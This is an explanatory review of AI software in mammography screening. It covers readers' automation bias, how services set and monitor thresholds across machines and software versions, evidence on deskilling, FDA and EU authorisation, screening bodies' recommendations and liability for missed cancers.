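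A short tutorial or video gives readers a general impression of AI. The Milan researchers propose more specific training, in which readers study the common failures of AI and discuss cases where people and the software disagreed. This could make readers' distrust more selective, because a reader who knows that a tool often misses small masses can search for those without distrusting everything else. Screening services would have to update the training whenever the software or its threshold changed.

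Readers may also need time to question a suggestion. In the experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts relied more on AI under time pressure. The 92 radiologists took an average of 89 seconds per mammogram when they decided correctly despite a wrong suggestion, compared with 79 seconds overall. The extra time may have helped them, or they may have slowed down because they had already noticed a problem. Conti and colleagues caution that earlier attempts to reduce radiologists' errors through shorter hours, fewer interruptions and less pressure for speed have had minimal effect.

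### Sorting the measures

In the table, "contradicted" means an experiment tested for a benefit and found none or the opposite. The experiments were small, so a modest benefit is still possible.

| Measure | Standing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap beside the AI's recommendation | Tested, with conflicting results | Fewer errors in Milan, but no significant effect among 92 radiologists |
| Recording a decision before seeing the AI | Tested, but not selective | Less agreement with the AI whether it was right or wrong |
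| Completing the search before any marks appear | Plausible | A missing mark cannot shorten the first search |
| Showing the AI's certainty | Plausible | A small gain, but only in combination with other output |
| Training on a tool's known failures | Plausible | Specific enough to be selective |
| Allowing more time | Plausible | More reliance on AI under time pressure |
| Heatmap without a recommendation | Contradicted | No significant gain in accuracy |
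| General videos or introductory tutorials | Contradicted | No significant effect on decisions |
| Keeping the AI's answer in the patient's file | Contradicted | More false alarms followed |

A service could target the riskiest changes by asking readers to give a reason, or get a colleague's opinion, whenever they withdraw a recall after seeing the AI result. In the Swedish experiment, which used a list with an unusually high share of cancers, about a third of the readings that changed from recall to clear with AI were of women with cancer. In real screening, far fewer of the withdrawn recalls would involve cancer, so the extra step would mostly delay correct decisions. A service would need to test whether it prevented enough missed cancers to justify the work.

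## How should a service set the threshold and watch for failure?

The threshold, or operating point, determines how many marks and flags the software produces, and readers can respond only to those. A service usually chooses the threshold using old mammograms with known outcomes. Google's NHS study shows how that choice can go out of date.

### Google's system on old and new mammograms

Kelly and colleagues, some of whom worked for Google, first ran the software on past mammograms from 115,973 women at five screening services, most of them screened in 2015 and 2016. They set a separate threshold for each service, using earlier mammograms from other women. The AI found more cancers than the first human reader. Its specificity was 94.3%, compared with the reader's 95.2%, a difference within the study's five-point margin for non-inferiority.

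The researchers then ran the software silently at 12 sites belonging to two London services between November 2023 and February 2024. The AI scored each new mammogram, but its output did not affect anyone's care. After about two weeks, the researchers checked how many women it would have recalled and raised the threshold.

| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Women scored at the first threshold | 1,358 | 2,320 |
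| AI recall rate | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader's recall rate | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Women scored at the reset threshold | 1,862 | 3,726 |
| AI recall rate | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First reader's recall rate | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Newer mammography machines probably explain part of the shift. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women X-rayed on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those X-rayed on its predecessor, so the problem was visible before the silent run. Human readers had also become more specific since 2016, especially at the second service, which widened the gap between them and the AI without changing the AI's recall rate.

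The AI still ranked mammograms about as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 per breast in both periods. However, a given score no longer indicated the same likelihood of cancer, and a new threshold can correct for that. If the ranking had worsened, moving the threshold would only have traded missed cancers for false alarms, or the reverse.

Two weeks was too soon to know which women had cancer, so Kelly and colleagues reset the threshold using recall rates. They wanted the AI's recall rate to be at most two percentage points above the first reader's, and the predicted number of arbitrations to stay below 2.5 times the number with human readers alone. The AI met the recall target at the first service, but at the second its recall rate was still more than five percentage points above the first reader's.

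A recall target can also mislead when the mix of first-time and returning women changes. In the older data, the AI recalled 7.1% of women attending for the first time, and the first reader recalled 11.8%. Among women who had attended before, the published figures imply rates of about 6.4% for the AI and 4.5% for the reader. If more first-time attenders came one month, the AI's recall rate would fall relative to the reader's even if the AI had not changed. A service should therefore compare the AI with the reader separately in each group.

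### What a lower threshold costs

When AI is the second reader, a lower threshold catches more cancers but sends more women to arbitration. Kelly and colleagues simulated this workflow on the older mammograms. The workflow removed 115,973 initial readings but increased arbitrations by 4,668, or 60%. If each arbitration counts as five readings, as in the London estimate, the workflow saved 32% of reading time.

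If almost every additional flag led to arbitration, flagging one more woman in every 100 would reduce that saving by about two percentage points. The saving would be 20% with 2.5 times as many arbitrations as human readers produce, and would disappear with four times as many. Detection also rose by 17.7% in the simulation, but the simulation could not include arbitrators' decisions. In the London study by Warren and colleagues, arbitrators' decisions removed most of the AI's advantage.

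When readers see the marks, a lower threshold leaves fewer cancers unmarked but adds false marks, which take time to check and can weaken trust in the correct ones. In the earlier model of an aided reader, sensitivity was 79.8% when the AI marked 80% of cancers and the reader recalled 90% of the women with marked cancers and 39% of those with unmarked cancers. Lowering the threshold so that the AI marked 85% of cancers would raise sensitivity to 82.4% if readers responded as before. Sensitivity would stay at 79.8% if the extra false marks led readers to recall only 87% of the women with marked cancers.

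A fall of three points is plausible because the newly marked cancers would have lower scores, and such cancers are often harder to see. Kelly and colleagues leave open whether a service should accept more false alarms, and perhaps less trust from its readers, to detect more cancers.

### Why one threshold may not fit every machine

In a Swiss screening programme, the meaning of an AI score depended on the mammography machine. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran commercial software from iCAD on 22,673 past mammograms. The median score for cancers found at screening was 75 out of 100 on Siemens machines, 74 on GE and 28 on Philips.

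With a single threshold of 23, the AI flagged 23.5% of the Siemens mammograms but 5.0% of the Philips ones. It left 16 of the 115 screen-detected cancers unflagged, 12 of them on Philips machines. Separate thresholds for each machine reduced the overall share flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% and the unflagged cancers from 16 to 14. Eight of those 14 were among the 33 cancers found on Philips machines, so the researchers suggest that a service may need to stop using the AI on some machines.

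These results are somewhat optimistic, because Blum and colleagues chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms. They chose thresholds that maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity. With six cancers per 1,000 women, this means one missed cancer counts the same as about 166 false alarms. A service should decide deliberately how many healthy women to flag for each cancer.

Separate thresholds do not solve the problem for readers who see the scores. A radiologist used to Siemens mammograms might find a score of 28 reassuring, although 28 was a typical score for a cancer on a Philips machine. Blum and colleagues warn that this could lead readers to dismiss suspicious findings.

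A service cannot rely on a correction borrowed from another programme. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) tested three AI systems on Swedish mammograms, and all three performed better on Philips images than on GE images. Applying a threshold set on Philips images to GE images reduced cancer detection by 13% to 33%, depending on the system. Applying a threshold set on GE images to Philips images increased false positives by 63% to 442%.

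The threshold also depends on which women's mammograms are used to set it. When Schurz and colleagues used only women in their forties, false positives in the whole screening population more than doubled with every system. A service should therefore calibrate on recent mammograms from its own machines, using women with its usual mix of ages and breast densities.

### What a software update can change

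A new version of the AI can change individual scores even when the averages look stable. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara, the product used in MASAI, on 117,709 Norwegian examinations.

| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations with the top score of 10 | 10.1% | 10.7% |
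| Screen-detected cancers scoring 10 | 642 of 737 | 689 of 737 |
| Screen-detected cancers scoring 1 to 7 | 32 | 10 |
| Interval cancers scoring 10 | 90 of 200 | 89 of 200 |

The update was an improvement overall, particularly for a service that gives low-scoring examinations one reader or none. But 24 interval cancers fell below a score of 10 while 23 rose to it, so the total at that score barely changed. Eleven cancers found at screening also fell below 10.

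A statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), describes one way to check for such changes. The software periodically scores the same reserved set of examinations, including difficult ones, and staff look for differences in the scores. This is a good test of a new AI version, but it cannot detect a problem with a new mammography machine, because the reserved images came from the old one. To check for that, a service needs images from the new machine.

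### Why drift is hard to see

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in the images, the women screened or the software that changes the AI's performance after setup. Because cancer is rare, a service can detect a change in how often the AI flags women long before a change in how many cancers the AI misses.

Suppose a service screens 24,000 women a year and finds nine cancers per 1,000, the rate in England. The AI flags 6.5% of women and 90% of the cancers that screening finds. The table gives approximate 95% margins for chance variation.

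| | One month | One year |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 2,000 | 24,000 |
| Women flagged by the AI | 130 | 1,560 |
| Margin on the AI recall rate | ±1.1 points | ±0.3 points |
| Cancers found at screening | 18 | 216 |
| Margin on the number of cancers | ±8 | ±29 |
| Margin on the share of cancers flagged | ±14 points | ±4 points |

A jump in the AI recall rate from 6.5% to 11.3%, the rate at the first London service, would be obvious within a week or two. But if the AI began flagging only 80% of cancers, it would miss about four a month instead of two, and nobody could distinguish that increase from chance.

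Kelly and colleagues estimate that a service needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers to measure sensitivity to within five percentage points. The example service would take eight to 11 months to find that many, and it would need the same number of cancers in each group of women it wanted to check separately. A smaller service would take longer. *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled* (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, 2024) reports that South Birmingham's service ran AI silently for eight months, during which its human readers found 78 cancers. The two London services found 73 during their silent run. Pooling results from services with the same software and machines would shorten the wait, but it could hide a fault at a single site.

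If readers can see the AI's output, automation bias can inflate the share of screen-detected cancers that the AI flags, which is a more serious weakness of this measure. When a reader clears a woman because the AI left her cancer unmarked, that cancer is not counted, because screening did not detect it. If readers recalled only women whom the AI had flagged, the share would be 100%, however many cancers the AI had missed.

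The same problem affects agreement between the AI and readers, which Brady and colleagues suggest as a substitute when the true outcome is not yet known. Agreement is a fair test if the readers decided before they saw the AI's output. Otherwise, agreement may only show how closely readers follow the AI.

### What to record

No single measure covers both the software and the people using it. The measures below also differ in how soon they would reveal a problem.

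| What to record | What a change could mean | When it would show |
|---|---|---|
| AI recall rate, by machine and by first or later screen | New equipment, new software or different women | Days to weeks |
| Share of AI flags that people overrule | Worse flags, or less trust in them | Weeks |
| Human decisions changed after seeing the AI, in each direction | More reliance on the AI | Weeks to months |
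| Reading and arbitration time | More marks, or less careful checking | Weeks |
| Examinations the AI cannot process | Different images or a different mix of women | Days to weeks |
| Technical failures | A broken connection between systems | The same day |
| Interval cancers, compared with the AI's output | Missed cancers or dismissed flags | Up to three years |

Several of these changes have both a harmless and a worrying explanation. If readers overrule fewer flags, for example, the flags may have improved or the readers may be checking them less. To find out which is more likely, a senior reader could examine a sample of overruled flags and changed decisions, starting with changes from recall to clear.

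A service can easily count the examinations it sends to the AI and the results it gets back, and comparing the two would quickly reveal a fault like the coding error in GEMINI. In London the AI's result was ready a median of 18 minutes after the X-ray, while the first human reading came two days later. A service with similar timing could notice a failure before anyone read the affected mammograms.

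Interval cancers take the longest to collect but are the most informative. At about three per 1,000 women, one year's screening in the example service would lead to roughly 72 of them over the following three years. Staff could sort them by what the AI had done:

- It marked the tumour and people dismissed the mark, which points to a problem in arbitration or with too many false marks.
- It marked only the wrong place, which points to a problem with the software.
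- It marked nothing although the tumour was visible, so both the software and the readers missed it, and false reassurance is possible.
- The tumour was not visible, so neither the AI nor the readers could reasonably have found it on that mammogram.

Brady and colleagues recommend re-evaluating AI at least once a year, and sooner after a change in equipment or software. They also advise deciding in advance whom to notify of a failure and how to work while staff look for the cause. A service that has replaced its second reader with AI would therefore need to be able to bring human second readers back at short notice.

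### Do readers lose skill after using AI for a long time?

Those readers would then have to work without the AI, as they already do for women whose mammograms it cannot process. If long use of AI had weakened their ability to find cancers unaided, the backup would be less safe than it looked. Sánchez searched the medical literature for direct evidence of such a loss and found only one study, which was about colonoscopy.

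In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

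The 19 doctors, who averaged 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a difference of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

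The study was not randomised, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, so other differences between the periods could have contributed. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The doctors may instead have searched less carefully when the AI they were used to was switched off.

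A later Norwegian trial did not find a lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of patients before and 30.0% after. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding one after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), which makes a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely.

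Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the doctors were still using AI on other days. The Polish study counted adenomas of any size, so its doctors may mainly have missed small ones that the Norwegian trial would not have counted.

Neither result transfers easily to mammography. A doctor doing a colonoscopy has to steer the camera and search at the same time, while a mammogram is a fixed set of images that a reader can study for as long as needed. A loss of skill would also be much harder to detect in breast screening, because cancers are rarer than adenomas. The Polish doctors found adenomas in 371 of 1,443 patients, and a screening service would need about 41,000 mammograms to find as many cancers.

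Services could look for a decline in readers' unaided skill by recording each reader's decision before showing the AI's output. This test would be imperfect, because a reader who expects help may search less carefully. It would also take years to produce a reliable estimate for one reader. An English reader with the minimum caseload would encounter about 36 cancers in a year, so the estimated share they caught would have a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points.

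## For which uses are these tools authorised, and who answers for mistakes?

Regulators authorise an AI tool only for its intended use, which covers the purpose, the users and the patients. The intended use can also cover the order of work, as when the FDA approved CAD only for a second look.

Authorisation to assist a reader does not cover replacing one, because the two uses need different evidence. A manufacturer can support a reading aid by comparing readers with and without it, but to support a replacement it has to show that screening still works without that reader. In the Korean study, AI-STREAM, breast radiologists using AI found more cancers than the AI alone, with fewer recalls. This result supports using the software as an aid but provides little evidence of how it would perform on its own.

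### What the FDA clears

Most AI mammography tools enter the American market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Carey lists four categories of radiology software in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

| Category | What the software does | What the radiologist still does |
|---|---|---|
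| Detection (CADe) | Marks areas that may be abnormal | Reads the whole examination |
| Diagnosis (CADx) | Assesses a lesion that the user has identified | Makes the diagnosis and decides what happens to the patient |
| Detection and diagnosis (CADe/x) | Finds, locates and assesses lesions | Reviews the images completely |
| Triage (CADt) | Flags whole examinations for earlier reading | Reads every examination, flagged or not |

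For the first three categories, the main question is whether people read better with the software. Ridley's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software* describes the 2020 rule for detection tools, which requires manufacturers to show that readers perform better with the tool. The FDA does not accept evidence for one category as evidence for another. A detection tool has to find abnormalities, while a diagnosis tool scores a finding the user has already picked out, so the two need different tests.

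In June 2025, the FDA issued a final order on tools that combine detection and diagnosis, which include much of today's mammography AI. Carey reports in *FDA issues final order reclassifying radiological CAD software* that the FDA put these tools in its middle risk class. Their output may inform a clinician's main decision but is not a substitute for the clinician's complete review or judgement.

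The American triage category is much narrower than triage in a programme such as MASAI, where the AI score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. An American triage tool can only reorder the queue. It cannot remove an examination or mark a location in the image.

CureMetrix's first-generation product, cmTriage, shows why that limit matters. According to FDA documents published by Innolitics, the company tested it on 1,255 past mammograms, 400 of them with cancer. The software flagged 86.9% of the cancers and left 88.5% of the normal mammograms unflagged, taking an average of 3.35 minutes per examination. The FDA cleared it in 2019 on the basis of these results. The software left about 52 cancers unflagged, which matters less when a radiologist reads every examination anyway. A clinic that treated a missing flag as an all-clear would miss those cancers, about 13% of the total.

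In April 2026 the FDA refused a petition from Harrison.ai, a maker of radiology software, to exempt all four categories from 510(k) review under certain conditions. Harrison.ai had argued, among other things, that radiologists would readily notice if a change made a device less safe or effective. The FDA rejected this argument because a reader often cannot know that the output is wrong before it leads to a misdiagnosis. On a screening mammogram, it may take a biopsy to tell a true mark from a false one. The experiments on automation bias support the FDA's position, since even experienced readers overlooked many of the AI's mistakes.

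The FDA also noted that, over several years, every device it cleared under one of the product codes had first been put on hold, partly because of problems with performance tests or results. Many of the manufacturers already had an authorised product. As an alternative to exemption, the FDA suggested predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer agrees future updates with the agency in advance.

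As of late 2026, no mammography tool has FDA clearance to report an examination without a radiologist. This year's new products are still aids, and the radiologist makes the decision. In April the FDA cleared a version of Lunit's tomosynthesis software with a choice of thresholds (Hall, 2026, *FDA Clears Updated Version of 3D Mammography Algorithm from Lunit*). In June it cleared a tool that compares current and earlier mammograms to help radiologists notice changes, DeepHealth (2026) announced. Using earlier images could remedy a weakness that the London arbitrators complained about.

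### Europe's first certificate for unread mammograms

In the European Union, a medical device needs a CE mark, and an independent organisation called a notified body must first assess all but the lowest-risk devices. In September 2026 the German company Vara, whose software radiologists used in the PRAIM study, announced the first CE mark for AI that reports mammograms as normal without a radiologist reading them. MedTech Dive reports that the AI is in risk class IIb, which means medium to high risk.

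Vara's CE certificate covers organised screening but not women with symptoms, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. At least one radiologist must read every examination that the AI does not classify as clearly normal. A service could therefore let the AI clear normal examinations and have a single radiologist read the rest. That would go further than the Córdoba trial, in which two radiologists read every examination that the AI had not cleared.

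The Next Web points out that PRAIM, the main study behind the certificate, did not test the certified use. In PRAIM, two radiologists read every mammogram, including those the AI labelled "normal". The control group offers an indirect check, because its radiologists read without the AI viewer. About 2% of the cancers they found were in women whose mammograms the AI classed as normal. That is a small loss, although the certified product may use a different threshold. PRAIM also cannot show how well radiologists would read the remaining mammograms if nobody read the normal ones.

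AITIC tested clearance prospectively, but it used Transpara, which is not authorised for autonomous use. The software that is certified for autonomous use has not been tested in a comparable trial.

Vara attributes its certification largely to a monitoring system called ATMON. It tracks each site's threshold, equipment, daily performance signals, cancer detection and recall, and returns the site to full human reading if these measures move outside set limits. ATMON should respond well to sudden changes, such as a new mammography machine that shifts the scores. It is less able to catch a gradual rise in missed cancers, which a single site's monthly figures would not reveal. A programme that adopted clearance because it was short of staff might also struggle to return to full human reading.

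The CE mark permits this use but does not require programmes to adopt it. Vara does not expect them to switch immediately, and some countries' screening guidelines do not allow this use.

### Automation bias in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a second set of rules to those for medical devices. Under the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by a notified body. The law firm Taylor Wessing says this covers most diagnostic imaging software. Industry groups wanted only the device rules to apply to such products, but EU lawmakers decided to keep both sets of rules.

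The EU AI Act's duties for these devices were due to begin on 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment published in July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Vara describes human oversight as something the Act already requires, but that duty won't apply to medical devices for more than a year and a half. It could also change before then, because the amendment lets the European Commission limit duties that duplicate the medical device rules, and a Commission proposal from December 2025 would make those rules the main framework.

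The human-oversight duty in *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires a manufacturer to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Those people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the article's term for a tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically.

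People who know about a bias may still be influenced by it. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed radiologists videos about the strengths and weaknesses of medical AI, but the radiologists' decisions did not change significantly. A manufacturer could perhaps meet this part of the duty with a warning or training module that had no effect on missed cancers.

Automation bias also depends on matters outside the manufacturer's control. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers, the companies that supply AI systems, does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. It also questions how anyone could enforce a duty to make people aware of the bias. In breast screening, the service decides how many mammograms a reader reads in a day, whether two readers see the same AI output, and often when that output appears. However, Article 14 lets a manufacturer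 specify measures for the service to carry out, so the manufacturer could require readers to record a decision before the AI's marks appear.

The article's wording about bias covers only over-reliance, but in Stockholm and London the more visible problem was that people dismissed correct flags. The separate duty to help people interpret the output might cover these dismissals, for example by requiring the software to show how it reached a mark.

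Article 14 does not expressly require a person to check each result. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risk and autonomy, which leaves room for a monitoring system like Vara's. The article requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, and not for reading mammograms.

### What screening bodies and women accept

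Authorisation allows a manufacturer to sell a tool for a given use. Screening programmes decide separately whether to adopt that use, and the bodies that advise them have been more cautious than one might expect from the Vara certificate.

The European Commission's breast cancer guidelines conditionally recommend AI as support for double reading, with two people still reading each mammogram. This is a narrower use than in MASAI, where only one person read most women's mammograms. The recommendation predates MASAI's interval cancer results.

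In the European Society of Breast Imaging's August 2025 recommendations, Schiaffino and colleagues wrote that AI could at least partly replace one of the two readers. They based this mainly on MASAI's early results, ScreenTrustCAD and the Hungarian programme, and rated the evidence as moderate. They also wrote that the best way to use AI was unknown, and made monitoring of recalls, biopsies and cancer detection a condition of any rollout. The two-year MASAI results, published in January 2026 and reported in HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), strengthen the case for replacing one reader, but not for replacing both.

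Schiaffino and colleagues found too little evidence to recommend AI for tomosynthesis, though they accepted its use during reading. This matters most in the United States, where tomosynthesis is widespread. It also matters when AI is used to clear examinations, because most of the cancers that the AI wrongly cleared in Córdoba were on tomosynthesis.

The society regards all commercial tools as optional aids whose findings a radiologist may always overrule. This position is hard to reconcile with autonomous clearance, where no radiologist sees the tool's finding.

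In Britain, the National Screening Committee advises ministers on which screening to offer. A review it commissioned, published by Freeman and colleagues in 2021, found that 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist and none matched two or more radiologists deciding together. The committee did not recommend AI for the screening programme. Those comparisons are now old. Google's system did better in the more recent study by Kelly and colleagues, but its accuracy figures also came from past mammograms.

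The NHS still requires two specialists to check each mammogram, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. The EDITH trial, which began inviting women in November 2026, will test whether one specialist with AI is enough for most of them. In the trial, a specialist will still look at every mammogram and NHS staff will make all clinical decisions, according to LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*. Replacing the second specialist with AI is therefore still a research question in British policy.

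| Use of the AI | United States | European Union | NHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks or scores for a reader | Cleared products | Certified products; accepted by the Commission's guidelines and the European society | Not yet routine |
| Replacing one of two readers | Rarely relevant, since most mammograms have one reader | Partly accepted by the European society, with monitoring | Only in EDITH |
| Clearing mammograms unread | No cleared product | One certified product; use depends on national guidelines | Not accepted |

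Women's survey answers are closer to these recommendations than to the new certificate. Few of the American patients and only a minority of the Dutch women were comfortable with AI alone.

In MASAI, where a radiologist still read every mammogram, hardly any women declined to take part. That may reflect acceptance of AI, but women who have come for a mammogram may also be reluctant to turn down what the clinic offers. EDITH will give another indication of acceptance, because its invitation letters let women opt out. Neither trial can show how many women would refuse to have their mammograms cleared by software alone.

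A woman can refuse the use of AI only if she knows about it. Brady and colleagues, writing for five radiology societies, count telling patients about the use of AI as part of transparency. If a service lets AI clear mammograms that no person has read, a general notice that "AI may be used" would leave out the practice that most women in the surveys objected to.

### Who is responsible for a missed cancer?

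Clinicians have traditionally answered for care that falls below an acceptable standard. Brady and colleagues expect that when AI is involved, liability may extend to its developer and the hospital or service that introduced it.

Where the AI sits in the workflow is likely to affect who is responsible for a mistake. If a radiologist dismisses a mark made by the AI, a patient's lawyer can ask the radiologist why. If the software clears the mammogram on its own, no radiologist has made a decision, so the lawyer would have to question the manufacturer and the screening service that chose the threshold. The service would probably be in a weaker position if the software was authorised only as a reading aid, because neither the authorisation nor the evidence behind it covered clearing mammograms.

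Bernstein and colleagues, who ran the chest X-ray experiment on recorded AI results, have also studied how jurors might judge radiologists' mistakes. In experiments published in 2025, more than 1,300 American adults read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what the participants learned about AI.

When no AI was involved, 56% of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 65% in the lung cancer case. When the AI had detected an abnormality that the radiologist missed, the figures were about 73% and 79%, so a radiologist who disagreed with a correct AI was worse off than one who had no AI. When the AI had missed it too, they were 50% and 64%, so agreeing with a mistaken AI gave the radiologist little clear protection.

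The participants were more lenient if they also learned how often the AI's positive results were false. Support for the patient fell to about 49% in the brain bleed case, but only to 73% in the lung cancer case, where the drop could be due to chance.

In a lawsuit over a cancer missed on a mammogram, it could be important for jurors to know how often the software's flags are false. At the threshold Kelly and colleagues used, around six in seven were. Jurors who hear only about the one correct flag the radiologist dismissed may not realise how many similar flags the radiologist had been right to dismiss.

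Participants judged a short written account alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case. Neither case involved mammography, and many countries do not use juries for medical negligence. The experiments are better evidence that disagreeing with AI makes a radiologist look bad than of how often a radiologist would lose in court.

Fear of such a lawsuit could still change how radiologists read. A patient whose cancer was missed may sue, but a healthy woman who has an unnecessary ultrasound or biopsy seldom has grounds to. So when the AI flags an area that a radiologist considers harmless, recalling the woman is legally safer for the radiologist, even if it is not better for the woman.

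If worry about liability had led the Stockholm panel to recall one in ten of the women whose AI-only flags it dismissed, total recalls would have risen by 13%. Some of the extra women recalled might have had cancer, so the same worry could also reduce under-reliance on the AI, but it would not help the panel tell which flags were right.

No trial has measured whether radiologists who face a greater risk of being sued recall more of the women the AI flags. Bernstein's chest X-ray experiment, which used recorded AI answers, is only weak evidence of this effect.

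Schiaffino and colleagues advise that radiologists may overrule AI without giving a reason in the report. This saves time and makes it easier to disagree with the AI, but it could leave a radiologist with little to show a court years later. A brief note, for example that the marked area had not changed since the last mammogram, would at least show that someone had looked at it. But writing one for every dismissed flag would take time, and radiologists might start recalling women to avoid the paperwork.
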